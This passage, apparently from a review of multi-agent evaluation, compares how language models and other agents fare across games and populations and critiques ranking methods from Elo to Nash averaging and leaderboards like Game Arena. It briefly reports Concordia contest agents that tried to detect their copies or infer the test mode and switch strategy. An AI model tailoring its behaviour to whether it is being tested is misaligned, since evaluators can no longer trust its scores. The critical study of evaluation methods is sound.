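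This check combines results from 18 games, so reversals within individual games could cancel out. The choice of games made a clearer difference. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games. In games between teams, one model filled every place on a team, so the tournament tested how models cope with new opponents but not with new teammates, which was where ALEM's mixed teams had trouble.

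He and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini write a strategy guide for itself after studying ten of its own games. In Werewolves, werewolves using the guide won 67% of games against GPT-5-mini villagers that had no guide, up from 37%. They did not test the guide against other models, so the improvement may partly reflect weaknesses particular to GPT-5-mini.

### A defector among cooperators

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested four open models in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt asked only for an action, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated with copies of themselves in every round. The smaller Llama-3-8B defected almost every time.

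They then tested all twelve ordered pairs of different models, so that each model played both first and second against every other. Both players always cooperated in the six pairings between larger models and almost always defected in the six that included the 8B model. In the latter six, each player cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds, based on the paper's measure of distance from equilibrium.

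Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this effect contagious, but every match had only two players and nothing carried over from one match to the next, so the experiment did not test whether defection spreads through a population. The larger models seem to have simply retaliated, as Tit for Tat does against Always Defect.

Retaliation also keeps the ranking stable. Ignoring the first few rounds, a larger model earns about 3 points a round with another larger model and 1 with the 8B model, which itself earns about 1 with everyone. If the 8B model has a share s of the population,

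- a larger model averages 3 × (1 − s) + 1 × s = 3 − 2s.
- the 8B model averages 1.

As s rises from 20% to 80%, a larger model's average score falls from 2.6 to 1.4 but stays above the 8B model's. A tester would badly misjudge the larger model's score in the new population but still rank the two models correctly. When the models reasoned step by step before acting, both patterns weakened and the results varied much more between runs.

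### Evolution with classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) mixed language models with classic strategies in evolving populations. In their main tournaments, 24 agents played an iterated prisoner's dilemma, starting with two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model. After each of several round robins, strategies that scored above average could gain copies and those that scored below average could lose them.

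The researchers varied the probability that a match would end after each round. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more advanced of the two model pairs they tested.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT's cooperation rate | Gemini copies in the fifth phase | GPT copies in the fifth phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
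| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, most matches last only one round, so there is little chance to retaliate. Most classic strategies open by cooperating, and an agent that defects against them earns 5 points. Gemini defected and its share of the population grew, while GPT kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase. The only other survivor was Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round. With almost everyone defecting, the remaining agents earned about 1 point a round against one another.

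Across the whole tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT 2.17. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that Gemini only needed to beat the average of each phase. The two averages also come from different populations, because GPT played only in the first two phases, when cooperators were still common, while Gemini's average includes the last two, when few were left to exploit.

Changing the ending probability changes both the game and the population that develops, so a separate tournament at the same 10% probability gives a cleaner comparison. It started with four copies each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a Bayesian strategy and a random player. Gemini grew to six copies and GPT shrank to three. In the tournament with the classic strategies, GPT had grown from two copies to three and Gemini had stayed at two.

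This looks like a reversal caused by the population, but the evidence is weak because each tournament ran only once. In another run with the classic strategies, the researchers put a random player back into the population in each phase, and Gemini finished with three copies to GPT's two. Either this small change or chance alone was enough to change the order.

Rounding may also partly explain the stability at 25%. The population update multiplies a strategy's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its score to the average, then rounds the result to a whole number. A strategy with two copies needs to score about 12% above average to gain a third, or about 13% below to lose one. Smaller differences leave the population unchanged, even if they persist in every phase.

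### Human entries in Colonel Blotto

In the prisoner's dilemma and the collective-risk game, new partners often changed which model did best. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) report a case where the leaders stayed much the same. They ran three Colonel Blotto tournaments, in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever sent more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match.

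The first tournament had 205 human entries. The second added one entry from each of several language models, and people still took all of the top ten places. The same allocation won both tournaments:

4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13.

On its own, the second result is weak evidence that people play better. If ten equally good models had entered alongside the 207 human entries, people would still take every place in the top ten about 62% of the time, because they would far outnumber the models. Adding a few entries also changes the population very little, so the result provides little evidence of how well the winning allocation would do in a different population.

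The third tournament addressed both problems by including as many model entries as human ones. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that, overall, people outperformed the models, whose allocations tended to be simpler and more stereotyped. People hardly changed their entries between tournaments, even though the best allocation depends on what the other entrants choose.

The allocation that won twice is still easy to beat. An opponent who knows the allocation can win five of the nine states with only 33 trips, by sending 5, 14, 4, 4 and 6 to the first, second, third, sixth and eighth states. It won because few entrants happened to exploit its weak points, and later entrants who had studied the results might exploit them more often.

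### Wording, seats and new versions

With language models, small changes to the test can alter the entries in the payoff table themselves.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the wording of their prisoner's dilemma but kept its strategic structure. The table shows how often the first player cooperated in self-play.

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
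| Named as the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The 8B model was the only defector in the named game, but it cooperated most often when the actions were called Circle and Square. The researchers ran the mixed pairings only with the named game, so the collapse of cooperation may be specific to that wording.

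A similar problem affects the collective-risk study. Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases from the prompt that hinted at an equal split. At 10% and 90% risk, Qwen's average contribution in self-play rose from 18.4 units to 34.7, and Qwen went from the lowest contributor to the second highest. The mixed-group and selection results came from the original prompt. If Qwen contributed as much in mixed groups without the hint, it would usually earn less than its partners and would probably lose its advantage in the population of six.

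Instructions about goals can also change how much an agent contributes. When the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff counted, GPT's contribution at 10% risk fell to 7.7 units, while Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20.

Player order can itself affect the outcome. In another game that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested, two players with opposite preferences had to choose between opera and football. In eleven of the twelve pairings, they mostly or always settled on opera, the first player's preference, whichever model went first. Opera was also listed first, so the cause could be the seat or the order of the options. Testing all ordered pairs at least prevents either effect from favouring one model. In the collective-risk games, each model occupied a fixed block of seats within a condition, so seat effects are harder to separate from those of group composition.

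Model updates can change the payoffs too. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with a 25% ending probability, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 47% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 77%. A tester who has results only for the older model would need to replay the matches with the newer model before predicting how the newer model would do in any population.

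## Ranking methods meant to resist changes in the field

An organiser who cannot predict the deployment population can still keep the ranking from depending on how many agents of each kind enter. Average scores do depend on this, because each extra copy of an agent counts as another opponent. Several methods try to avoid this by weighting the same match results differently.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

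An Elo rating gives each agent a single number, R, and uses it to predict every pairing:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(i) − R(j)) / 400)).

Elo predicts the result of a match using only the difference between the two agents' ratings. An agent with a 200-point lead is expected to win 76% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead 91% of the time. After each match, the original system adjusts both ratings in proportion to the gap between the actual and predicted results, so the final ratings depend partly on the order of the matches. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula but fits all the ratings to all the results at once, so the order doesn't matter.

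Both assume that odds multiply. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, A should beat C six times for every loss. If this rule holds for every three agents, new entrants do not change the differences between the existing agents' ratings, apart from chance. This is an advantage over average scores.

When the rule fails, the ratings depend on the field too. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. All three get a rating of 0. If someone enters a second copy of C, A has two opponents it loses to and B has two it beats. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of matches between the four agents then gives A a rating of about −90 and B about +90, while both copies of C stay at 0.

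These ratings predict that B will beat A 74% of the time, but A wins 99% of their matches. With ten copies of C, the ratings would be about −370 and +370. More matches would not help, because the best fit only has to match each agent's total wins, and many different tables have the same totals.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tried giving each agent two extra numbers, u and v, to capture cycles. The model then predicts the log-odds of a win, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

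log-odds that i beats j = r(i) − r(j) + u(i) × v(j) − v(i) × u(j).

They tested this on eight Go programs, including the two AlphaGo versions and Zen from the earlier example. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings among those three, while the extended model was right in all of them. Better predictions for each pairing make it easier to calculate scores in a new mix of the same agents. But r(i) is still an average over the field, so a clone can change a ranking based on it.

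### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, the main proposal of Balduzzi and colleagues, replaces the equal weights of a round robin with weights from an equilibrium:

1. Convert the win rates into log-odds and put them in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game between two players who each choose a mix of agents and want it to beat the other player's mix.
3. Find an equilibrium of this game, which is a mix that no agent beats on average.
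4. If there are several, choose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
5. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mix.

In the example with A, B and C, each agent gets a third of the weight and a score of 0. When the second copy of C enters, A and B keep a third each and the two copies get a sixth each. A win rate of 99% is a log-odds of 4.6, so A's score is

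1/3 × 4.6 − 1/6 × 4.6 − 1/6 × 4.6 = 0.

Many entrants that are not clones also leave Nash averaging scores unchanged. If a new agent loses to the equilibrium mix on average, that mix is still an equilibrium of the larger table, so every existing agent keeps its score.

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the method ranks the rest by their results against it. If several agents share the weight, they tie for first. A perfect record has infinite log-odds, so the calculation for the three Go programs uses win rates instead. The equilibrium gives 62.5% of the weight to AlphaGo's value version, 25% to Zen and 12.5% to the policy version. All three have a win rate of exactly 50% against this mix, although the policy version led by nearly 7 percentage points when the three were equally common.

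*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* used Nash averaging to choose opponents for testing. Ten simulated football teams from different training schemes played a million matches, and Nash averaging gave positive weight to three of them. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. These figures exaggerate the cycle because they count draws in favour of the first team named. But three teams can all have positive weight only if they are exactly level or beat one another in a cycle. If they form a cycle, any ranking by a single number must either tie all three or get the favourite wrong in at least one pairing. Testing new teams against all three makes it harder for a team to look good by exploiting one style of play.

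For two-player zero-sum games, a standard linear program can find an equilibrium quickly. Playing the matches takes longer, because the method needs a result for every pair of agents.

Small errors in those results can also have large effects. In another of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents beat one another in a cycle, with A losing only narrowly to C, and all three score 0. If A's win rate against C rises from just under 50% to just over, A beats both of the others and receives all the weight. B's score then drops from 0 to −1.5, equivalent to an 18% win rate. An organiser would therefore need to repeat the calculation on resampled match results to see whether a ranking is stable.

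In a larger demonstration, Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents, one of them a human player, and 54 Atari video games, treating the games as opponents. The human tied for first place. The researchers concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited current programs. This shows that the choice of weights can change an important conclusion, but not that Nash averaging predicts performance on new games better than an ordinary average does.

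### α-Rank

Equilibria are harder to use outside two-player zero-sum games. Suppose players can choose only among the three prisoner's dilemma strategies from the first section. Everyone playing Always Defect is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing Tit for Tat. Always Defect ranks first in one and last in the other, so the ranking depends on which equilibrium is chosen. Outside two-player zero-sum games, finding even one equilibrium can also take an impractical amount of computation.

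*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems by modelling evolution. The process is much like the one Huynh and colleagues used for the collective-risk game, but with a separate population for each role. Rare newcomers, called mutants, either take over their population or die out, and the agents that hold their population for the largest share of time in the long run rank highest. The parameter α sets how strongly population members prefer to copy higher scorers, and the method uses a large value.

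The process always has a unique long-run result, and it can handle games with more than two players or with different roles. The computing time is polynomial in the number of line-ups (combinations of agents in the available roles), but that number grows quickly. For example, ten agents for each of six roles give a million line-ups.

α-Rank does not ignore clones. Consider a one-population version of the three-agent cycle in which selection is so strong that a mutant always takes over if it beats the current agent and always dies out if it loses. At first, each agent has a third of the time. When a second copy of C enters, twice as many possible mutants can replace A, so A's share falls to 20% and B's rises to 40%. This favours B for the same reason that the Elo ratings did.

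The table adds a case in which a new agent D beats A but loses to B and C. All the figures are calculated from the methods' definitions, assuming equally likely mutants for α-Rank.

| Method | A, B and C | With a second copy of C | With D, which beats only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, in Elo points | 0, 0, 0 | A −90, B +90, C 0 | A −93, B +93, C +93 |
| Nash averaging, in log-odds | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | A, B and C still 0 |
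| α-Rank, share of time | a third each | A 20%, B 40%, each C 20% | A 20%, B 40%, C 30% |

D changes α-Rank's order even though D's own share is only 10%. An entrant that loses to every other agent would have no effect, because it could never take over the population.

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to agents from AlphaGo, AlphaZero, simulated football and poker. α-Rank's ranking is most relevant to an organiser who expects people to copy whichever agents are winning. Someone deploying one agent into a fixed population needs that agent's average score there, which α-Rank does not estimate.

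### Voting methods and deviation ratings

An organiser can also treat a test as an election. Each opponent or task counts as a voter, whose ballot ranks the agents by their results against it, and a voting rule combines the ballots. This is useful when tasks use different scoring scales, because the rule uses only the order of the agents on each ballot.

One such rule, the maximal lottery, assigns each candidate a probability so that no other candidate, or mix of candidates, would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. A candidate that beats each of the others by a majority gets all the probability, but if the majorities form a cycle, several candidates share it. The lottery is an equilibrium of a zero-sum game based on the voting margins, so a linear program can calculate it quickly.

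Copying a candidate only divides its probability among the copies, but copying a voter can change the result. In the three-agent cycle, the opponents' rankings also form a cycle, and each agent gets a third of the probability. If a second copy of C enters as both a candidate and a voter, B ties with A and beats both copies of C by three votes to one, so C's probability falls to zero. If the organiser instead takes the margins from matches between the agents, the rule becomes almost the same as Nash averaging, and the extra copy doesn't change the result.

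*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that compared ranking methods by their error against a known true ranking. Elo was a reliable baseline, but Soft Condorcet Optimization, a method inspired by voting theory, did better on real Atari data. So a method that can fail badly on a deliberately chosen cycle may still do well on ordinary results.

Deviation ratings, which Luke Marris and colleagues introduced in 2025, extend protection against clones to games with any number of players and mixed interests. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a line-up of agents from a probability distribution, and no player can gain on average by ignoring the draw and always using one particular agent. An agent's rating is the average gain, negative if the player would lose, from always using that agent instead. The method picks the distribution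 that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

A clone has the same gains as the original, so it adds no new constraint and changes no rating. In the three-agent cycle, every agent's rating is 0 with or without the second C. Adding an agent that is not a clone can still change the ratings by making a different mix optimal. The calculation needs a series of linear programs that cover all line-ups, so it has the same problem with large groups as α-Rank. Marris and colleagues demonstrated the method on several kinds of data, including evaluations of language models.

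*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Siqi Liu and colleagues, also from 2025, applies the idea to leaderboards where users submit prompts and compare two models' answers. If many users submit similar prompts, a model that answers them well gains Elo points, which gives developers a reason to improve further on those prompts. Liu and colleagues treat evaluation as a three-player game in which one player chooses prompts and the other two choose models. An equilibrium of this game gives redundant prompts no extra influence. However, the number of similar prompts may show what people want from a model, and a method that ignores repetition would then lose useful information about deployment.

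### Equilibrium weights and deployment weights

The same objection applies to every method based on an equilibrium. These methods calculate the weights from which agents can beat which, and there is no reason to expect agents to appear in those proportions in deployment.

In an extreme case, the field of 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, one equilibrium puts all its weight on the program that plays at random. Every program averages zero against that program, so all 43 would tie, including Greenberg, which averages 288 points against the field, and the program that always plays rock. The maximum-entropy rule would choose a more even mix if another equilibrium existed, but the example shows that an equilibrium score can hide large differences in performance against the field. An organiser with a reasonable estimate of the deployment population should use that estimate to weight the payoff table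 instead.

A new kind of agent can also reverse the order. Suppose one agent beats everyone, so Nash averaging ranks the rest by their results against it. Agent X wins 40% of its matches against this champion and agent Y wins 30%, so X ranks above Y. Then a new agent enters and beats all of them, including the old champion. X wins 10% of its matches against the new agent and Y wins 20%, so Y now ranks above X, although neither has changed. An average of win rates over a large field would change much less when one agent enters.

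A defender of these methods can reply that the weights at least do not depend on which agents happened to enter or how many copies of each there were. The University of Southampton's 60 programs gained their advantage through numbers, and a method that ignores clones would have counted any helpers that played identically as one. To change the order under Nash averaging, a team would have to submit an agent that beats the current mix on average, and learning that such an agent exists is useful.

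This is a good reason to use an equilibrium ranking when people may try to manipulate the entry list or strong opponents are likely to seek out an agent's weaknesses. It is a weaker reason when most opponents in deployment will be ordinary. Balduzzi and colleagues describe Nash as a "harsh master" and acknowledge that a user may have good reason to prefer other weights.

### Current leaderboards for language models

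Recent tests of language models mostly keep Bradley-Terry ratings and adjust how they use them. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by how much they gain in business negotiations. Its statistical model fits the share of the gains that each side wins, not just who won, and corrects for which side spoke first and for advantages built into each role. The researchers screened 326 models down to 13 by removing near-identical versions and models that failed basic negotiation tasks. Because they removed clones by hand, the ranking depends on which versions they considered too similar.

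*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) centres ratings separately in each group of competitors, because a rating has no meaning outside the group it came from. It converts the result of each three-player match into separate wins and losses between pairs, so the ratings cannot show whether an agent does well only when a particular third player is present.

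Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, is a much larger example. By November 2026, its leaderboard covered 39 language models and ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word game for teams. Plomecka and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Turn each match into a win, loss or draw between two models.
2. Give every game the same total weight, so that the 28,326 bargaining matches count no more than the 8,838 chess matches.
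3. Fit one Bradley-Terry rating per model across all ten games.
4. Refit the ratings on 500 resampled sets of matches to estimate their uncertainty.

The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.

A separate program decides which matches to play. It fits ratings within each game and calculates q, its confidence that it has each pair in the right order. Up to 95% confidence, a pair keeps its full target number of matches. Above that, the program multiplies the target by

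1 − ((q − 0.95) / 0.05)³.

At 98% confidence, for example, a target of 100 matches falls to 78. Game Arena played 147,015 matches this way, compared with 384,200 if every scheduled pair had played its maximum, and its bill for model use fell from an estimated $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 points of each other played about 96% of their maximum, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%. (The program counted each team match as four results, which overstated its confidence in two of the games. The other eight saved almost the same proportion.)

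### What the Game Arena results show about cycles

Plomecka and colleagues state that the leaderboard assumes a single transitive strength for each model, and they leave methods that relax this assumption to future work. They do not report a test for cycles.

The match scheduler makes this omission more important because its confidence in the ranking of two models depends partly on their results against other models. If A beats B easily and B beats C easily, the scheduler assigns high confidence to A being better than C and schedules fewer matches between A and C, which are the matches that would reveal a cycle. It still schedules a few matches between every new pair, so a complete reversal would probably show up, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed.

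The tests of the scheduler provide limited reassurance about cycles. In simulations, it cut the number of matches by 62% to 76% and recovered the true order almost perfectly, but the results were drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, which cannot produce cycles. The researchers also replayed the scheduler on real results from a complete chess tournament between 18 models. Using only 24% of the matches, it produced a ranking that had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.978 with the full tournament's, compared with 0.959 when the same number of matches was spread evenly. However, the scheduler's ranking and the full tournament's both came from Bradley-Terry fits, so a cycle could distort both in the same way.

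One number is not enough to describe a model across all ten games. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of the nine games it played and second in two, but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines to complete squares. The overall ratings imply that it beats Claude Fable 5.2 about 60% of the time, but the Dots and Boxes ratings imply that it does so less than 1% of the time in that game. The top of the leaderboard does not depend much on any one game, because the same four models remain in the top four when any single game is removed.

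### How new models moved the older ratings

Plomecka and colleagues say that all their ratings depend on the set of models, but the order changed little when their leaderboard grew from 23 models to 39. Among the 15 original entries that stayed the same, only two of the 105 pairs changed order, and no model moved more than one place. This is good evidence that the order can stay nearly the same when many similar models are added.

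The ratings themselves moved more. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 on a scale that keeps the average of the 15 unchanged models fixed. Each figure has a 95% interval of less than 9 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The new opponents may have suited GPT-5.5 less well than the old ones, but they may not be the only cause, since eight of the older models had also received new supporting software. The ratings of those eight changed much more, and one gained 101 points.

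The choice of matches can also change a rating. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back, using results drawn from its existing ratings in each game. For the top three models, the new overall rating settled 61 to 71 points too low. They traced the difference to the scheduler, which gave the returning model a larger share of close opponents in the simulation than it had originally faced. This matters because a model's strength varies from game to game, so no single strength explains every result, and the scheduler's choice of matches acts like a choice of test population.

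The leaderboard also includes 14 models from OpenAI and only five from xAI. If models from the same company play alike, a weakness against OpenAI's style will tend to lower a model's rating more than a weakness against xAI's. Game Arena could check this by recalculating the ratings with each company given equal weight. It could also look for cycles in the complete chess tournament, where all 153 pairs played 40 games each.

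## Test designs for agents that will meet a mixed population

Ranking methods reweight matches already played, so they cannot show how an agent would do against opponents it has never met. A tester who expects a mixed population also has to vary which agents play.

### Held-out co-players in Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of test games for trained agents, was an early design of this kind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains its purpose with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and their share could change overnight if a competitor recalled its product.

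Each Melting Pot test combines a game with a held-out population. Developers can train in the game as much as they like, but their agents never meet the held-out players before the test. The tester fills the seats in one of three ways:

- In visitor mode, most players are held-out. This usually tests whether an agent can pick up the conventions of the majority.
- In resident mode, most players are the agents under test. This usually tests whether their way of cooperating survives a few strangers.
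- In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of one agent.

The score is the average for the agents under test, leaving out the held-out players.

One of the games has sixteen players who plant and eat berries. Berries ripen faster when most plants are the same colour, and each player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one visitor test, four agents that prefer red join twelve players who plant green, so the visitors have to accept green. In another, the twelve plant red. An agent that always planted red would look good in the second test and bad in the first.

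The 2021 results included clear cases of proxy failure. Some agents were trained on the group's average reward instead of their own. In two of the games, they scored about as well in self-play as agents trained on their own reward, but with unfamiliar co-players their scores were closer to those of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

Universalisation tests revealed a different weakness. In a game about running chemical reactions, one type of agent did well with its training partners and with strangers but badly with copies of itself. Some of these agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

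*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set from about 85 tests to more than 250, and its results show that such scores can mislead. In one cooking test, an agent that moved at random did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent held-out players, while the trained agents interfered with them. Without a random baseline, a tester could mistake the co-players' skill for the agent's.

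The other problem came from rescaling the scores. Agapiou and colleagues set the worst agent's score in each test to 0 and the best agent's to 1. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent lost so many points that all the trained agents appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. Rescaling this way makes an agent's score depend again on which other agents are being evaluated, even when its co-players are fixed.

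The ranking of the three main training methods also changed between the two editions, and the method that ranked last in 2021 ranked first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues mainly credit a component they added to that method's training. But they changed the agents and the tests together, so the results don't show how much each change affected the ranking. Running the old agents on the new tests would have helped separate the two effects.

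### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that applied the same design to language models. The agents played five kinds of text-based social game, including haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. All ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the 25 teams wrote only the code around it, so differences between agents came from that code.

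During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score in public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents in 14 held-out scenarios with unfamiliar co-players, in both resident and visitor modes. The top five and a baseline agent then played with one another in a final.

| Agent | Elo in the first stage | Elo in the final | Place in the final by three voting rules |
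|---|---|---|---|
| Cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) | 1st |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) | 2nd |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) | 3rd |
| Super Agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) | 5th |
| Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) | 6th |
| Megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) | 4th |

Megamind went from first to last by Elo between the first stage and the final. It led the baseline by 111 points in the first stage, which predicts that it would do better in 65% of comparisons, and trailed it by 26 in the final, which predicts 46%. These gaps are easier to interpret than Megamind's 155-point drop, which means little on its own because the six finalists' ratings average 1500 and the final was a stronger field.

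In the first stage, Elo and all three voting rules put Megamind first or joint first. Under one of these rules, Copeland's method, it beat each of the other 24 entries and the baseline in a majority of comparisons. In the final, it beat only two of five opponents. The first-stage methods agreed because they all summarised the same results. Their agreement showed that Megamind's first place did not depend much on the formula, but it was no evidence that Megamind would lead against a different set of agents.

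In the final, all four methods ranked the same three agents highest and in the same order, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign of robust cooperation. This agreement is good evidence about how those six agents play with one another, but another set of finalists could produce a different order.

Chance may explain part of Megamind's fall. The top five were within 26 points of one another in the first stage, and the published ratings have no error margins. The voting rules still ranked Megamind above the baseline in the final, so there is stronger evidence that it lost first place than that it fell to last.

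Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the held-out scenarios, which Smith and colleagues say may be a sign of overfitting. Some teams also designed for the test format. One agent tried to detect its own copies and cooperate with them, which could help in resident mode, where copies are the majority. Another tried to work out whether it was in resident or visitor mode and changed its strategy to match. The two agents finished 20th and 23rd by Elo, so neither approach worked well, but testers should still expect developers to optimise for a known ratio of copies to strangers.

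### Varying the share of selfish strategies

Resident and visitor tests cover only a few mixes. A composition sweep changes the share of one type step by step, so it can show the share at which results start to get worse.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write strategies for repeated games, half with a "Collective" instruction to put the group first and half with a "Selfish" one. Each model then turned its strategies into code. The researchers ran sweeps in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Groups of 256 are practical because running the code requires no further calls to the model.

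For each mix, the researchers drew strategies at random, played 20 rounds and added up everyone's points, repeating this 200 times. They rescaled the total so that 0 was the lowest possible in the game and 1 the highest. Unlike Melting Pot's scale, this one doesn't depend on which other agents were tested.

In each round of the public goods game, every player keeps or contributes 1 unit. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. With strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini, welfare collapsed when the Collective share was around 40%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, welfare stayed fairly high even when every strategy was Selfish.

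A second game gave everyone a bonus if at least half the group contributed. Total points are highest when exactly half contribute, so groups made up entirely of Collective strategies contributed too much. Claude's groups needed only about 40% Collective strategies to do well, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%.

Group size mattered most in the third game, where players harvest a shared resource that grows back only if they leave enough of it. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies did well in every mix. In groups of 64, even a group using only Gemini's Collective strategies reached just 50% of the possible welfare, while Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size. Someone who tested only groups of four would probably choose Gemini and get poor results in a larger deployment.

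All the strategies in a group came from the same model, so these sweeps show what happens in a mixed population when users give one model different instructions. They don't show what happens when users choose different models.

### Individual score and group welfare

The sweeps recorded only the group's total, which doesn't show who benefited. When four players in the public goods game each contribute one unit, each gets 2 points a round, for a total of 8. If one stops contributing, the other three contributions double to 6 and everyone receives 1.5, but the free rider also keeps its own unit and gets 2.5.

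| Contributors out of four | Each contributor's points | Each free rider's points | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | none | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | none | 1.0 | 4 |

As in the collective-risk game, an agent that contributes less than its partners earns more than they do, here by 1 point, but each additional free rider lowers the group total by 1. Free riding therefore improves an agent's rank by individual score but worsens its rank by group total. A deployer needs the individual score to know what its own users will gain, and the group total to know how the agent affects everyone it meets.

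Individual scores also help predict which agents will spread. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher scores. The table gives averages from the end of 100 runs in which strategies from all three models were in the same population.

| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective instruction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
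| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Bonus if half contribute | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Bonus if half contribute | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, copying the winners led to mostly Selfish populations and low welfare in all three games, partly because the payoffs change with group size. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each unit it puts in when the group has four members, but only about 3% when it has 64. The results also depended on how strongly users preferred higher scores, and Willis and colleagues present them as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

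Melting Pot offers a third useful measure, the average score of the held-out players. In the 2021 tests, agents trained on the group's reward usually scored lower than agents trained on their own reward, but the held-out players usually scored higher with them. In one game, the agents trained on the group's reward greatly raised the held-out players' average score while making those players' scores slightly less equal.

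### Estimating the payoff table once

Empirical game-theoretic analysis, an approach that the computer scientist Michael Wellman and colleagues helped to develop, uses a payoff table to separate playing from scoring:

1. Choose the agents to include.
2. Play every combination of them often enough to estimate each agent's average payoff.
3. Treat the resulting table as the game, and use it to calculate scores, equilibria or the effects of copying for any mix of these agents.

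Testing every combination of five agents in a two-player game takes only 15 pairings, including matches between copies of the same agent. In the six-player game, Huynh and colleagues tested 55 of the 210 possible combinations: five with a single model and 50 with two (ten pairs with five possible splits each).

The table shows what this leaves out. Its last column gives the probability of each kind of group when six players are drawn at random from a large population split equally among the five models.

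| Different models in the group | Combinations | Share of random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 4% |
| 3 | 100 | 35% |
| 4 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 12% |

The tested combinations would make up only 4% of the groups in such a population. If one model had a 90% share and the other four had 2.5% each, the tested combinations would make up 91%. Testing only pairs is therefore reasonable when one model dominates or when, as in Huynh and colleagues' simulations, new models arrive so rarely that no more than two are ever present, but it provides little information about an evenly mixed market.

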